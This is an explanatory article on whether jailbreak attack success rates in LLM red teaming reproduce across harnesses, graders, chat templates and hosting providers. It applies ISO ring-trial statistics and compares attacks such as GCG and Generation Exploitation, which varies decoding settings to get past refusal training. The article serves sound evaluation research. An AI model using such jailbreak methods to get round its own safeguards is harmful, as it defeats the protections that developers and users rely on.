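# Reproducibility of red-teaming results across tools, graders and hosting providers

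## What goes into a red-teaming result

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to see whether it will misbehave. The term came from the military by way of computer security, where a red team plays the attacker against its own side. Most red teaming targets large language models, which are programs that write text in response to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or fake news. The red team looks for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get an answer anyway.

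In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in red-teaming results from a list of weaknesses to a number, the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a grader counts as successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66 of them.

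An attack success rate (ASR) of 12% is a property of the model only under stated test conditions, just as 100 °C is the boiling point of water only at a stated pressure.

### One attempt from start to finish

Wan and colleagues give a mild example of a single attempt, in which someone wants a fake news headline. Researchers call the bare request a behaviour, goal or forbidden prompt, and normally take it from a fixed list so that every target gets the same requests. The target is the model the red team is attacking, or that model together with its safeguards.

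The attack turns the request into the text that the target will receive. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this step as a transformation of a base prompt into a new one. The transformation may leave the prompt unchanged, follow a fixed pattern, or use a second language model to reword the prompt and try again after each refusal. This second model needs instructions on what to look for, and according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), those instructions affect both the attacks it writes and the harms that are found.

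The harness is the software that builds the prompts, sends them to the target, collects the responses and calls the grader. Much of its work goes unnoticed. In PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, the code that talks to the target retries after a connection failure and adds the earlier conversation to each new message (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). If the target is an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, it also has a scaffold, which is the code that splits tasks, calls the tools and runs the model in a loop.

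The next component is the chat template, the fixed markup that turns a conversation into the single string of tokens (short pieces of text) that a language model continues. It wraps the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the user's and assistant's messages in markers that the model learned in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, shows two models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, that use different templates. One uses markers around each user message, and the other uses a label for each speaker. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, and that without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. If a badly formatted prompt produces nonsense, the output contains neither a refusal nor anything harmful, and a grader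 could count the attack as a success or a failure. The harness applies the template when researchers run the model on their own machines. When they rent the model, the provider's servers usually apply it where the researchers can't see it.

The provider is the company whose servers run the model, and an endpoint is an address where it offers the model. An open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone may download, can have many providers. A provider may add API-side filters, which are checks outside the model that block or alter a prompt or a response. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs both prompts and responses through classifiers that rate hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content on four levels of severity. The filters are on by default, and some customers can adjust them separately for prompts and responses. According to Microsoft, when a filter acts, the harness receives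 either an error or a response that lists "content_filter" as the reason it ended. Misinformation is not one of the four categories, so the fake headline would probably pass unless an optional classifier for jailbreak attempts caught the wording.

The model then generates a response, usually picking each token partly at random. The harness or the provider's defaults set the degree of randomness (the temperature) and the maximum number of tokens in the response. In Wan and colleagues' example, the model answers with an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is untrue.

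The grader, also called a judge, scorer or evaluator, determines whether that counts as a success. A keyword rule that searches for refusal phrases would find none and count it as a success. A safety classifier, a model trained to sort harmful text from harmless, may or may not have a category for misinformation. A language model's verdict depends on the criteria in its prompt, and a person may well decide that the joke couldn't harm anyone. Wan and colleagues found classifiers in 39 of the 76 papers they examined, language-model graders in 35, keyword rules in 14 and human graders in 13, often in combination.

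The tally also involves choices. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts, the provider's filter stops 30, and the grader counts 20 of the rest as successes. The ASR is 20% if the blocked attempts count as failures, and about 29% if the harness drops them as errors. A team that tries each request ten times and reports the share of requests that succeeded at least once will get another figure.

### The rate as a function of the set-up

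Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, gave the rate a formal definition:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the unwanted behaviour and $g$ is the attack, which produces the test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The target $f$ returns $T$ tokens for each prompt, and the classifier $c$ gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The left-hand side lists the behaviour, the attack and the target. It leaves out $c$ and $T$, reasonably enough, because HarmBench holds those constant. Once they are free to vary, and once another company hosts the target, more of the path has to go in:

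$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(r_i,p_i),\qquad r_i=F_{\text{out}}\Big(M_{\phi}\big(F_{\text{in}}(C(H(A(p_i))))\big)\Big)$$

The second expression reads from the inside out. The attack $A$ rewords the request $p_i$, the harness $H$ packs it into messages, and the chat template $C$ adds the markup. The input filter $F_{\text{in}}$ then passes or blocks the prompt, though a provider may well filter before it applies the template, which swaps $C$ and $F_{\text{in}}$. The model $M$ answers under settings $\phi$, such as system prompt, temperature and maximum length, and the output filter $F_{\text{out}}$ checks the answer. The grader $J$ compares the response $r_i$ with the original request. If a filter blocks the attempt, $r_i$ is an error message. The sum must also follow the chosen tally rule. For example, a rate per goal needs one term per goal rather than one per try.

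Only $M$ stands for the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise argues that observed harm rates in general depend on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who attacks, and by what means) and the sampling protocol. On this account, changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

Whether anything besides $M$ belongs in the measurement depends on its purpose. A bank that wants to know how its chatbot will behave needs to include the filters, because its customers will encounter them too. A researcher who wants to know what safety training did to a model needs to exclude them. Both can get a correct figure, but the two figures will differ, so problems arise when someone reports either one without describing the set-up.

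### The tools

In early 2024 almost every research group used its own set-up. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. These overlapped so little that nobody could rank the attacks. They also found that the number of tokens generated, which nobody had standardised, could by itself change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. To address these problems, they created HarmBench, a benchmark with a fixed set of test items and a fixed way of scoring them. It uses one classifier to grade everything except copyrighted text.

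Two more benchmarks appeared within months. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, thought that existing graders gave too much credit for mere non-refusal. Their own grader asks a language model three things about a response: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

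An average of such scores is not strictly an ASR, because a vague but willing answer earns part of a point. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six graders with human labels and chose Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model. GPT-4 did about as well, but its owner could change it at any time. The team also published the attack prompts and the responses, so others could check a result without rebuilding the attack.

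These benchmarks tested models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are now several generations old. Parts of the benchmarks are still used, however, and Wan and colleagues included HarmBench's classifier among eight graders chosen to reflect common practice. Each benchmark fixed a single grading method to make results comparable. This worked within each benchmark, but the methods differed between them. HarmBench and JailbreakBench figures for the same model come from different requests, different graders and responses of different lengths (512 tokens in HarmBench, 150 by default in JailbreakBench).

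Other tools of the same period had different aims. Garak, from the chip maker Nvidia, is a scanner modelled on Nmap, a program that probes computer networks for open services (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024, *garak*). It sends batches of ready-made prompts, called probes, to a target, and detectors (keyword rules or classifiers) check the output for the matching failure. Its designers intended it for exploration and discovery, which they distinguished from benchmarking. However, the OECD's catalogue entry, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, presents the logs as a basis for comparison across models and runs.

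PyRIT users build an attack by choosing a target, converters that alter prompts, a scorer, and an orchestrator that connects them. A memory component stores every exchange. Microsoft's own red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives the reasons for automating: wider coverage, and enough repetitions to estimate how likely a failure is when the model's answers to the same prompt vary.

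Inspect is even more general, a harness for evaluations of any kind, from coding to safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation lists over 200 ready-made evaluations and support for more than 20 model providers, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and smaller hosts such as TogetherAI and Groq. A user can send the same test to a different provider by changing little more than the model's name, so it is easy to switch without thinking of it as a change to the experiment.

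| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves to the user | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours, response length, graders | Attack and target | Mazeika and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden prompts, scoring rubric | Attack, target, the model that applies the rubric | Souly and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 behaviours, system prompts, chat templates, sampling settings, grader | The attack and its implementation | Chao and colleagues |
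| Garak | Probes and their detectors | Target, choice of probes, what counts as a failure in context | Derczynski and colleagues |
| PyRIT | The interfaces between parts, the record of conversations | Target, attack, converters, scorer | Lopez Munoz and colleagues |
| Inspect | The division into dataset, solver (whatever produces the answers) and scorer | The content of all three, and the provider | UK AI Security Institute |

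The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed 23 such tools and placed them on a scale from convenience to flexibility, with Garak near the convenience end and Inspect near the flexibility end. More than half of the tools that could directly run tests offered an AI model as a scorer. The survey found no discussion of these scores' reliability in the documentation and no explicit provision for human scoring.

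Inspect's standard model-graded scorer has the model under evaluation grade its own answers unless the user names another grader, so anyone who compares two models with this default is also comparing two graders. An AI grader's behavior also depends on its own model, prompt, template and perhaps provider. Chao and colleagues had to write a new prompt for Llama-3-70B because it often refused to grade under an existing one. Souly and colleagues caution that results from a hosted grader may not be reproducible if the provider changes it, and they supply a small model to run locally instead.

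### Who relies on the figures

Kaur writes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model and compares the results with earlier versions or set thresholds. Suppose a developer's ASR falls from 15% to 5% between two versions, but the team also switched to a stricter grader. The change of grader may explain the entire drop. If so, the team will wrongly credit its new safety training and stop looking for the remaining weakness.

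Kaur also reports that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight decisions. If a regulator limits the attack success rate without specifying the test set-up, the limit favours the company with the most lenient grader or the weakest attacks. Even two honest laboratories testing the same model can get results on opposite sides of the limit if they use different harnesses.

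The published figure may describe the model at one provider, behind one set of filters, while a buyer plans to run it at another provider or with the filters turned down. What counts as harm can also differ between buyers. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a failure in one context may not be one in another, and a scanner's detectors cannot account for whether the buyer runs a law firm or a games company.

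Researchers use ASRs to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a defence works, or that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 against 0.40 for its rival. Whether the higher score means the new attack is better depends on what each number estimates. Chao and colleagues note that replaying old attack prompts against a new defence gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by adapting to that defence. A defence can therefore look strong simply because nobody has yet tailored an attack to it.

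How much this weakens a conclusion depends on the conclusion. "This model fails 12% of the time" is fragile because a change in any term of the formula can change the figure. "Model A resists attack better than model B" may still hold under a harsher grader that lowers both rates alike, though not under one that treats the two models' styles of answer differently. One genuine case is enough to show that "this model can produce working malware", even if a filter at another provider blocks it. Laboratories in chemistry and medicine have long used methods such as the ring trial, in which several laboratories measure the same items by the same written method, to find out which kinds of result carry over. Red teaming faces the same question of whether a finding holds when the harness, the grader or the provider changes.

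## Repeatability and reproducibility in ring trials

In a ring trial, also known as a round robin or interlaboratory study, an organiser divides a batch of material, such as ore or blood serum, into identical samples and sends them to several laboratories with the same written instructions. Each laboratory measures its sample several times. The organiser compares the repeats from one laboratory to learn how much results vary when nothing has changed, then compares the laboratories' averages to learn how much extra variation comes from using different people and equipment.

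The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the terms and calculations for ring trials in its ISO 5725 series of standards. The American standards body ASTM has a standard for the same purpose, E691. In a red-teaming ring trial, the sample would be a target, the instructions would cover everything from the list of requests to the grading, and the result would be an ASR.

### Precision and trueness

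Part 1 of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) divides accuracy into two components. Precision is how closely independent results agree under stated conditions. ISO normally expresses it as a standard deviation, so a larger number means worse precision. Trueness is how close the long-run average of the results is to the true value.

Precision depends heavily on the conditions, and ISO names two extremes, both of which use the same method on identical items. Repeatability is precision when the same operator repeats the test in the same place, on the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different operators run the test in different places on different equipment.

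Intermediate precision lies between repeatability and reproducibility. Part 3 of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) lists the factors that may vary within one laboratory, including the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the batch of reagent and the time between measurements. Its example is a factory laboratory that works in three shifts, with different people using different instruments. In chemical analysis, the standard deviation under such conditions may be two or three times that under repeatability conditions. When 35 laboratories measured the copper in copper ore, letting time pass between measurements was enough to make the standard deviation 1.5 times as large.

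| Term | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Method, items, people, equipment, place | Nothing, apart from a short lapse of time | One team runs its whole test three times in an afternoon |
| Intermediate precision | Method, items, laboratory | One or more named factors | The same team repeats the test a month later with another engineer at the keyboard |
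| Reproducibility | Method, items | Laboratory, people, equipment | Four teams run one written protocol, each with its own staff and machines |

Part 2 of the series, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), treats a "laboratory" as a combination of operator, equipment and test site. One company with two separately equipped red teams could therefore count as two laboratories.

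Trueness is harder to establish than precision because it requires a reference to compare the results with. Laboratories replace the true value with an accepted reference value, which may come from theory, a certified measurement or a consensus among expert groups. If none of these exists, ISO uses the mean of a specified population of measurements. No certified reference exists for an ASR. Human labels can serve as a consensus reference for the grader, but they cover only the responses that the harness collected.

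Good precision therefore does not guarantee a correct result. A grader that marked every response as a success would have perfect repeatability and reproducibility, because it would give an ASR of 100% in every run and every laboratory.

### Other uses of the same words

Computer scientists use these words differently, and their definitions have changed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. In 2020 it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. A result now counts as reproduced if a different team obtains it with the original authors' code and data, and as replicated if a different team uses materials developed completely independently. Badges issued before the change keep their old meaning, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 corresponds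 to a "reproduced" badge today.

Neither definition quite matches ISO's. ISO requires the same method on different equipment, and it isn't obvious whether software counts as method or equipment. Suppose four red teams follow one written protocol. If the protocol specifies a harness and its version, the harness is part of the method, and the exercise resembles ACM's reproduction. If the protocol only describes what to send and how to grade the responses, each team's own harness is equipment, and the exercise is closer to replication.

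In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) use "reproducibility" in yet another sense. They put 15 questions about bird flu to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each question had a basic form and five rewordings, each of which told the model to reason in a particular style, and they asked every version 30 times. They then used software to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction.

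The team defines repeatability as the average similarity among the 30 answers to one unchanged question, which fits ISO's definition well. It defines "reproducibility" as the similarity between answers to the five rewordings. But one team did all the work through the same interfaces, so the study provides no evidence of what another laboratory would find. In ISO's scheme, when one team deliberately changes the wording, it is testing intermediate precision at most. The new wording could also count as a change to the item itself.

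Both models scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5's reproducibility was significantly higher than its repeatability. Under ISO's definitions, that could happen only by chance in the estimates, because results from different laboratories contain all the variation found within one laboratory plus any variation between laboratories. Dalla Pria and colleagues, however, calculated repeatability by comparing single answers with one another. For reproducibility, they first averaged the 30 answers to each rewording and then compared the five averages. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation, so the reproducibility score can easily come out higher. The team states its definitions clearly and took them from an earlier framework, but a reader who knew only the ISO terms would conclude that the chatbots had passed a much harder test.

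### The variance model

ISO's model splits each result into three parts:

$$y_{ij}=m+B_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the result of run $j$ in laboratory $i$, and $m$ is the overall mean. The laboratory effect $B_i$ is how far laboratory $i$'s results tend to fall above or below $m$. The run error $e_{ij}$ varies from run to run even when conditions are unchanged. $B_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_L^2$ (between laboratories) and $\sigma_r^2$ (repeatability), respectively.

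Consider two runs by the same team. Both contain the same $m$ and the same $B_i$, so these cancel when one result is subtracted from the other:

$$y_{i1}-y_{i2}=e_{i1}-e_{i2},\qquad \text{with variance } 2\sigma_r^2.$$

If the runs come from two different teams, only $m$ cancels. The difference now includes two laboratory effects as well as two run errors, and its variance is $2(\sigma_L^2+\sigma_r^2)$. The sum in the brackets is the reproducibility variance:

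$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_L^2+\sigma_r^2$$

To estimate these quantities, the organiser calculates the variance of the runs within each laboratory and averages these variances to get $s_r^2$. The between-laboratory variance takes one more step. The average of $n$ runs in one laboratory still contains some run error, with variance $\sigma_r^2/n$, so the laboratory averages spread out slightly more than the laboratory effects do. The organiser therefore subtracts that part:

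$$s_L^2=s_{\bar y}^2-\frac{s_r^2}{n}$$

where $s_{\bar y}^2$ is the variance of the laboratory averages. These formulas have been stable for a long time. ISO replaced the 2019 text of part 2 with ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), but the main changes it lists are corrected typos, consistent subscripts and updated references.

### Four teams, one protocol

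Suppose that four teams run the same red-teaming protocol on the same target, three times each, and get these invented ASRs:

| Team | Three runs (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 22, 24 | 22 | 2 |
| B | 30, 32, 34 | 32 | 2 |
| C | 21, 23, 25 | 23 | 2 |
| D | 41, 43, 45 | 43 | 2 |

Every team has a variance of 4, so $s_r^2=4$ and the repeatability standard deviation is 2.0 percentage points. The overall mean is 30%. The team averages differ from it by −8, 2, −7 and 13 points. The squares of these differences add up to 286, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of teams) gives 95.3. Then

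$$s_L^2=95.3-\frac{4}{3}=94,\qquad s_R^2=94+4=98,\qquad s_R\approx 9.9.$$

The reproducibility standard deviation is almost five times the repeatability standard deviation, so about 96% of the variance of a single result comes from differences between teams.

ISO uses each standard deviation to set a limit on how much two results should differ 95% of the time. For normally distributed errors, the limit is $1.96\times\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation. Two runs by one team should therefore differ by less than about 5.6 points, and two runs by different teams by less than about 28. Suppose a developer's ASR fell from 15% to 5% between model versions, and these standard deviations applied at that level. The drop would be convincing if one team had measured both versions, but if two teams had measured one version each, it could easily be due to the difference between the teams.

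Extra runs barely help when comparing results from two teams. If each team reports the average of three runs, the limit for one team falls from 5.6 to 3.2 points, but the limit for two teams only falls from about 28 to about 27. Even a thousand runs per team would not reduce the between-team variance of 94. Team A might report 22% with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 27%. That interval correctly describes what Team A would find if it kept running the test, but it doesn't include the overall mean of 30%, and Team D's average is far outside it.

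Four teams are too few to estimate precisely how much teams differ. On the usual assumption of normality, the 95% confidence interval for the between-team standard deviation runs from about 5 to 36 points, so the trial establishes that the teams disagree but only roughly by how much. The overall mean of 30% is not necessarily correct either. Each laboratory effect is measured from the average of all the laboratories, and Team D could be the only one whose harness works properly.

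Precision can also depend on the level of the result. The part 2 procedure is to analyse each level separately and then check for a relationship between the standard deviation and the mean. An ASR can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a limit of 28 points makes little sense for a target that fails 2% of the time. A trial would need to include targets with low, medium and high ASRs for its limits to apply widely.

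### Checks for outliers

One faulty laboratory can distort every estimate, so the organiser checks the data before calculating the final figures. Cochran's test checks for a laboratory whose repeats vary too much. It divides the largest within-laboratory variance by the sum of the within-laboratory variances. In the example this gives 4/16, or 0.25, which is the lowest value possible with four teams. Grubbs' test checks for a laboratory whose average is too far from the rest. It divides the largest distance from the overall mean by the standard deviation of the averages, which gives 13/9.76, or 1.33, for Team D.

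Mandel's $h$ and $k$ summarize similar information for every laboratory at once, usually in a chart. $h$ is the difference between a laboratory's average and the overall mean, divided by the standard deviation of the laboratory averages. $k$ is the laboratory's own standard deviation divided by the typical one. Teams A to D have $h$ values of −0.82, 0.20, −0.72 and 1.33, and each has a $k$ of exactly 1. A very low $k$ also deserves attention. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists better technique, excessive rounding and incorrect use of the method as possible causes. If a red team's three runs agree to the last decimal, its harness might have saved the first set of responses and reused them.

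None of the four teams counts as an outlier, but the tests have little power with so few teams. Grubbs' statistic must exceed 1.48 to flag a team at the 5% level, and with four teams it cannot exceed 1.5. If the other three averages stayed the same, Team D would need an ASR of about 82% to be flagged.

The organiser first looks for a technical explanation for a flagged result, such as a calculation error or a mix-up of samples, and corrects the result if possible. Unexplained results beyond the 5% threshold but within the 1% threshold, known as stragglers, stay in the data. The organiser normally removes unexplained results beyond the 1% threshold, unless the statistician has a good reason to keep them, and the final report must state what was removed. In red teaming, there is good reason to be reluctant to remove a result, because the team that reported it may be the only one that followed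 the protocol correctly, or the only one whose provider had switched off a filter.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

ISO 5725 applies to results on a continuous scale. It covers an ASR, because the standard allows a result calculated from many observations, but not the verdict of success or failure on a single attempt. ISO's technical report *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods and their results* (2021) compares several approaches for such binary results.

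One approach is to code success as 1 and failure as 0 and keep the rest of the variance model. If laboratory $i$ gets a success with probability $p_i$, its within-laboratory variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the between-laboratory variance is the variance of the $p_i$.

Another approach asks how often two results agree. Accordance is the probability that two results from the same laboratory are identical, and concordance is the probability that two results from different laboratories are identical. They correspond to repeatability and reproducibility. For a laboratory with $x$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimated accordance is the share of pairs that match:

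$$A_i=\frac{x(x-1)+(n-x)(n-x-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The organiser averages this over the laboratories. To calculate concordance, the organiser counts in the same way across all pairs of results from different laboratories.

Suppose two teams each send one attack prompt to the same target ten times. One team records a success every time and the other never does. Accordance is 100%, because each team's results all agree, and concordance is 0%. The pooled ASR of 50% would suggest that the attack succeeds about half the time, which neither team observed.

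Real cases are less extreme. In one trial described by ISO, ten laboratories each tested five times for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and the other two each detected it in three of their five tests. Accordance was 88% and concordance was 85%.

When successes are rare, accordance and concordance can be almost equal even if teams' success rates differ greatly. Suppose an attack prompt works 1% of the time for one team and 5% of the time for another. Accordance and concordance are then both about 94%, because nearly every pair of results consists of two failures. ISO warns for this reason that the gap between accordance and concordance is a poor measure of how much laboratories differ. In red teaming, the warning applies to the models whose safety training has worked best, because their ASRs are lowest.

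Significance tests on these figures can mislead as well. For the *Listeria* data, a test that compares the laboratories' counts directly finds a difference between laboratories ($p=0.04$), while a test that compares accordance with concordance doesn't ($p=0.34$). In a trial of a skin-allergy test, four of five laboratories got three positives out of three and the fifth got one. For that trial, the direct test found no difference ($p=0.14$), but the test on accordance and concordance did ($p=0.01$). The latter test treats each percentage as a count out of 100 pairs, however many pairs there were. The skin-allergy trial had only 15 pairs within laboratories, so the test greatly overstated the evidence. Reporting the raw counts for each team is safer.

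### Several sources of variation at once

A single laboratory effect $B$ combines everything that differs between teams. If it is large, it is worth breaking down, and Part 3 of ISO 5725 recommends identifying the factors behind it, measuring the contribution of each and reducing it where possible.

Suppose the four teams' protocol named a grader but did not specify its version. Teams A and C used the old version, with average ASRs of 22% and 23%, and Teams B and D used the new one, with 32% and 43%. The between-team variance among teams using the same version is about 29, compared with 94 across all four teams. Adding a version number to the protocol could then remove much of the disagreement. With only four teams, this might still be a coincidence, and a proper test would have each team use both versions.

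The number of runs such tests require grows quickly with the number of factors. In what ISO calls a fully nested design, each factor sits inside another, as when every laboratory has two operators and each operator has two instruments of their own. With two levels per factor and two repeats, an experiment on $t$ factors, including the laboratory, needs $2^t$ results from every laboratory. Four factors would require 16 complete red-teaming runs per team.

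Graders and harnesses don't have to be nested. Every grader can judge the responses from every harness, and statisticians call factors combined in this way crossed. Generalizability theory extends the variance model to several crossed factors. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s for educational and psychological tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the examiner and the choice of questions as well as on the pupil. In red teaming the targets take the place of the pupils. For target $t$, grader $j$ and harness $h$, the model is

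$$y_{tjh}=m+T_t+J_j+H_h+(TJ)_{tj}+(TH)_{th}+(JH)_{jh}+e_{tjh}$$

$T_t$ is the real difference between targets, averaged over graders and harnesses. $J_j$ is a grader's general leniency, which raises or lowers every target's ASR equally. $(TJ)_{tj}$ is the interaction between target and grader. A grader may be more lenient towards one particular target, perhaps because it misreads that model's style of refusing. The harness also has a general effect and a target-specific effect, and $(JH)_{jh}$ covers particular pairings of grader and harness. The last term contains the remaining variation, including run error.

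The coefficient G is the share of the variance in observed comparisons between targets that comes from the targets themselves. If a study averages over $n_J$ graders and $n_H$ harnesses,

$$G=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{TJ}^2}{n_J}+\dfrac{\sigma_{TH}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_Jn_H}}$$

A G of 1 means any grader and harness would put the targets in the same order with the same gaps. A grader's general leniency doesn't appear in the formula because it cancels when one target is compared with another. It doesn't cancel in claims about a single target's ASR, so the coefficient for those claims, usually written $\Phi$, adds $\sigma_J^2/n_J$, $\sigma_H^2/n_H$ and $\sigma_{JH}^2/(n_Jn_H)$ to the denominator.

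To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the variance is 100 for targets, 60 for graders, 40 for harnesses, 20 for target-by-grader, 30 for target-by-harness and 10 for the remainder, with no interaction between grader and harness. One grader and one harness give a G of 100/160, or 0.63, but a $\Phi$ of only 100/260, or 0.38. With three graders and two harnesses, G rises to 0.81 and $\Phi$ to 0.61. "Model A resists attack better than model B" is therefore better supported than "this model fails 12% of the time", provided that the interactions are small, which only data from crossed designs can show.

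G has two weaknesses in this setting. It depends on the choice of targets, so adding one very weak model to the study increases $\sigma_T^2$ and raises G even though the measurements are no better. It also treats the graders as a random sample of all the graders that someone might reasonably use. In practice, researchers choose graders because they are popular or cheap, and several may rely on the same underlying language model. Three graders that share a model may agree with one another far more than with a fourth that uses a different one.

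### A new laboratory or a new method

The comparison between red teaming and ring trials fails in one important respect, because a ring trial holds the method fixed. ISO assumes in part 1 that the laboratories measure identical items in exactly the same way, and its definition of reproducibility includes the words "same method". A thermometer under the arm usually reads lower than one in the mouth, but doctors would not call the gap poor reproducibility, because these are two methods with a known difference.

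Changing the grader or harness usually changes the method too. HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's scoring rubric apply different criteria to a response, so their results would differ even if the same careful person used both. Changing the provider may change the equipment, the method or the item being tested, depending on whether the second provider really serves the same model.

Most published evidence on red teaming comes from single teams that changed one factor, such as the tool, grader or hosting provider, and kept the rest constant. The nearest ISO term for what they measured is intermediate precision, but it doesn't fit exactly. ISO's list of intermediate factors includes operators, equipment and time, but not the method, and part 1 of ISO 5725 treats the comparison of alternative methods as a separate task.

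The variance model makes clear what such a study can establish. Let $\delta$ be the effect of replacing one grader with another. If one team grades with both, its laboratory effect cancels:

$$y_{\text{new}}-y_{\text{old}}=\delta+e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}$$

This is an efficient way to measure $\delta$, and if both graders judge the same stored responses, the variation in the target's answers also drops out. But the study can't estimate $\sigma_L^2$, because $B$ is no longer in the equation. A team that tries ten graders and finds a range of 15 points has learned how much the grader matters in its own set-up. Another team with the same ten graders might get the same range around a very different average.

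If two papers by different teams use different graders, their results differ by $\delta+B_1-B_2+e_1-e_2$, and nobody can separate the parts. With the variances from the four-team example, a gap of 21 points between the papers could arise even if the two graders were equivalent. More repeats can't solve the problem, because $\delta$ stays the same however many runs each team averages.

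## Whether two success rates measure the same quantity

A gap between two ASRs counts as irreproducibility only if both teams were trying to measure the same thing. The variance model assumes this by giving every laboratory the same overall mean $m$. Suppose half the teams in a ring trial reported how often a single try succeeds, and the other half reported how often at least one of 100 tries succeeds. The organiser would find a very large between-laboratory variance even if every team made no mistakes.

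According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research has questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results. The report lists factors that affect the outcome, including the red team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has tools. Some of these differences may be unwanted variation, but others may mean that two teams measured different things, in which case more careful work would not make their results agree.

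### From an observed rate to a claim

Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity that someone wants to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why it matters with a medical example. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three, nobody would conclude that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Their argument about ASRs goes roughly as follows:

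1. The claim that one attack or model is better than another covers more than the attempts a team happened to make.
2. An ASR can therefore support the claim only as an estimate of an underlying probability of success.
3. Three things fix that probability: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of attack, such as what the attacker knows and may change.
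4. If comparing two such probabilities would tell us nothing about the claim, comparing estimates of them tells us nothing either. The probabilities must be worth comparing, which the team calls conceptual coherence.
5. Each ASR must also measure its own probability well. The test prompts have to represent the goals, and the grader has to apply the criteria. The team calls this measurement validity.
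6. Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if both conditions hold.

Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee that the two success rates measure the same quantity. If a developer trains a new model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures what it did before. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but both versions can apply the same definition of toxicity.

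### Any success among 392 tries

The team's main case comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open-weight model, they reported an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that adds computer-generated text to the request.

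For GCG, the study collected one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, it collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and a classifier judged only that one. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which the only response succeeded.

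If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For a request with a 1% chance per try, that gives

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can thus appear almost perfect. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would count any success among 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produces while it searches.

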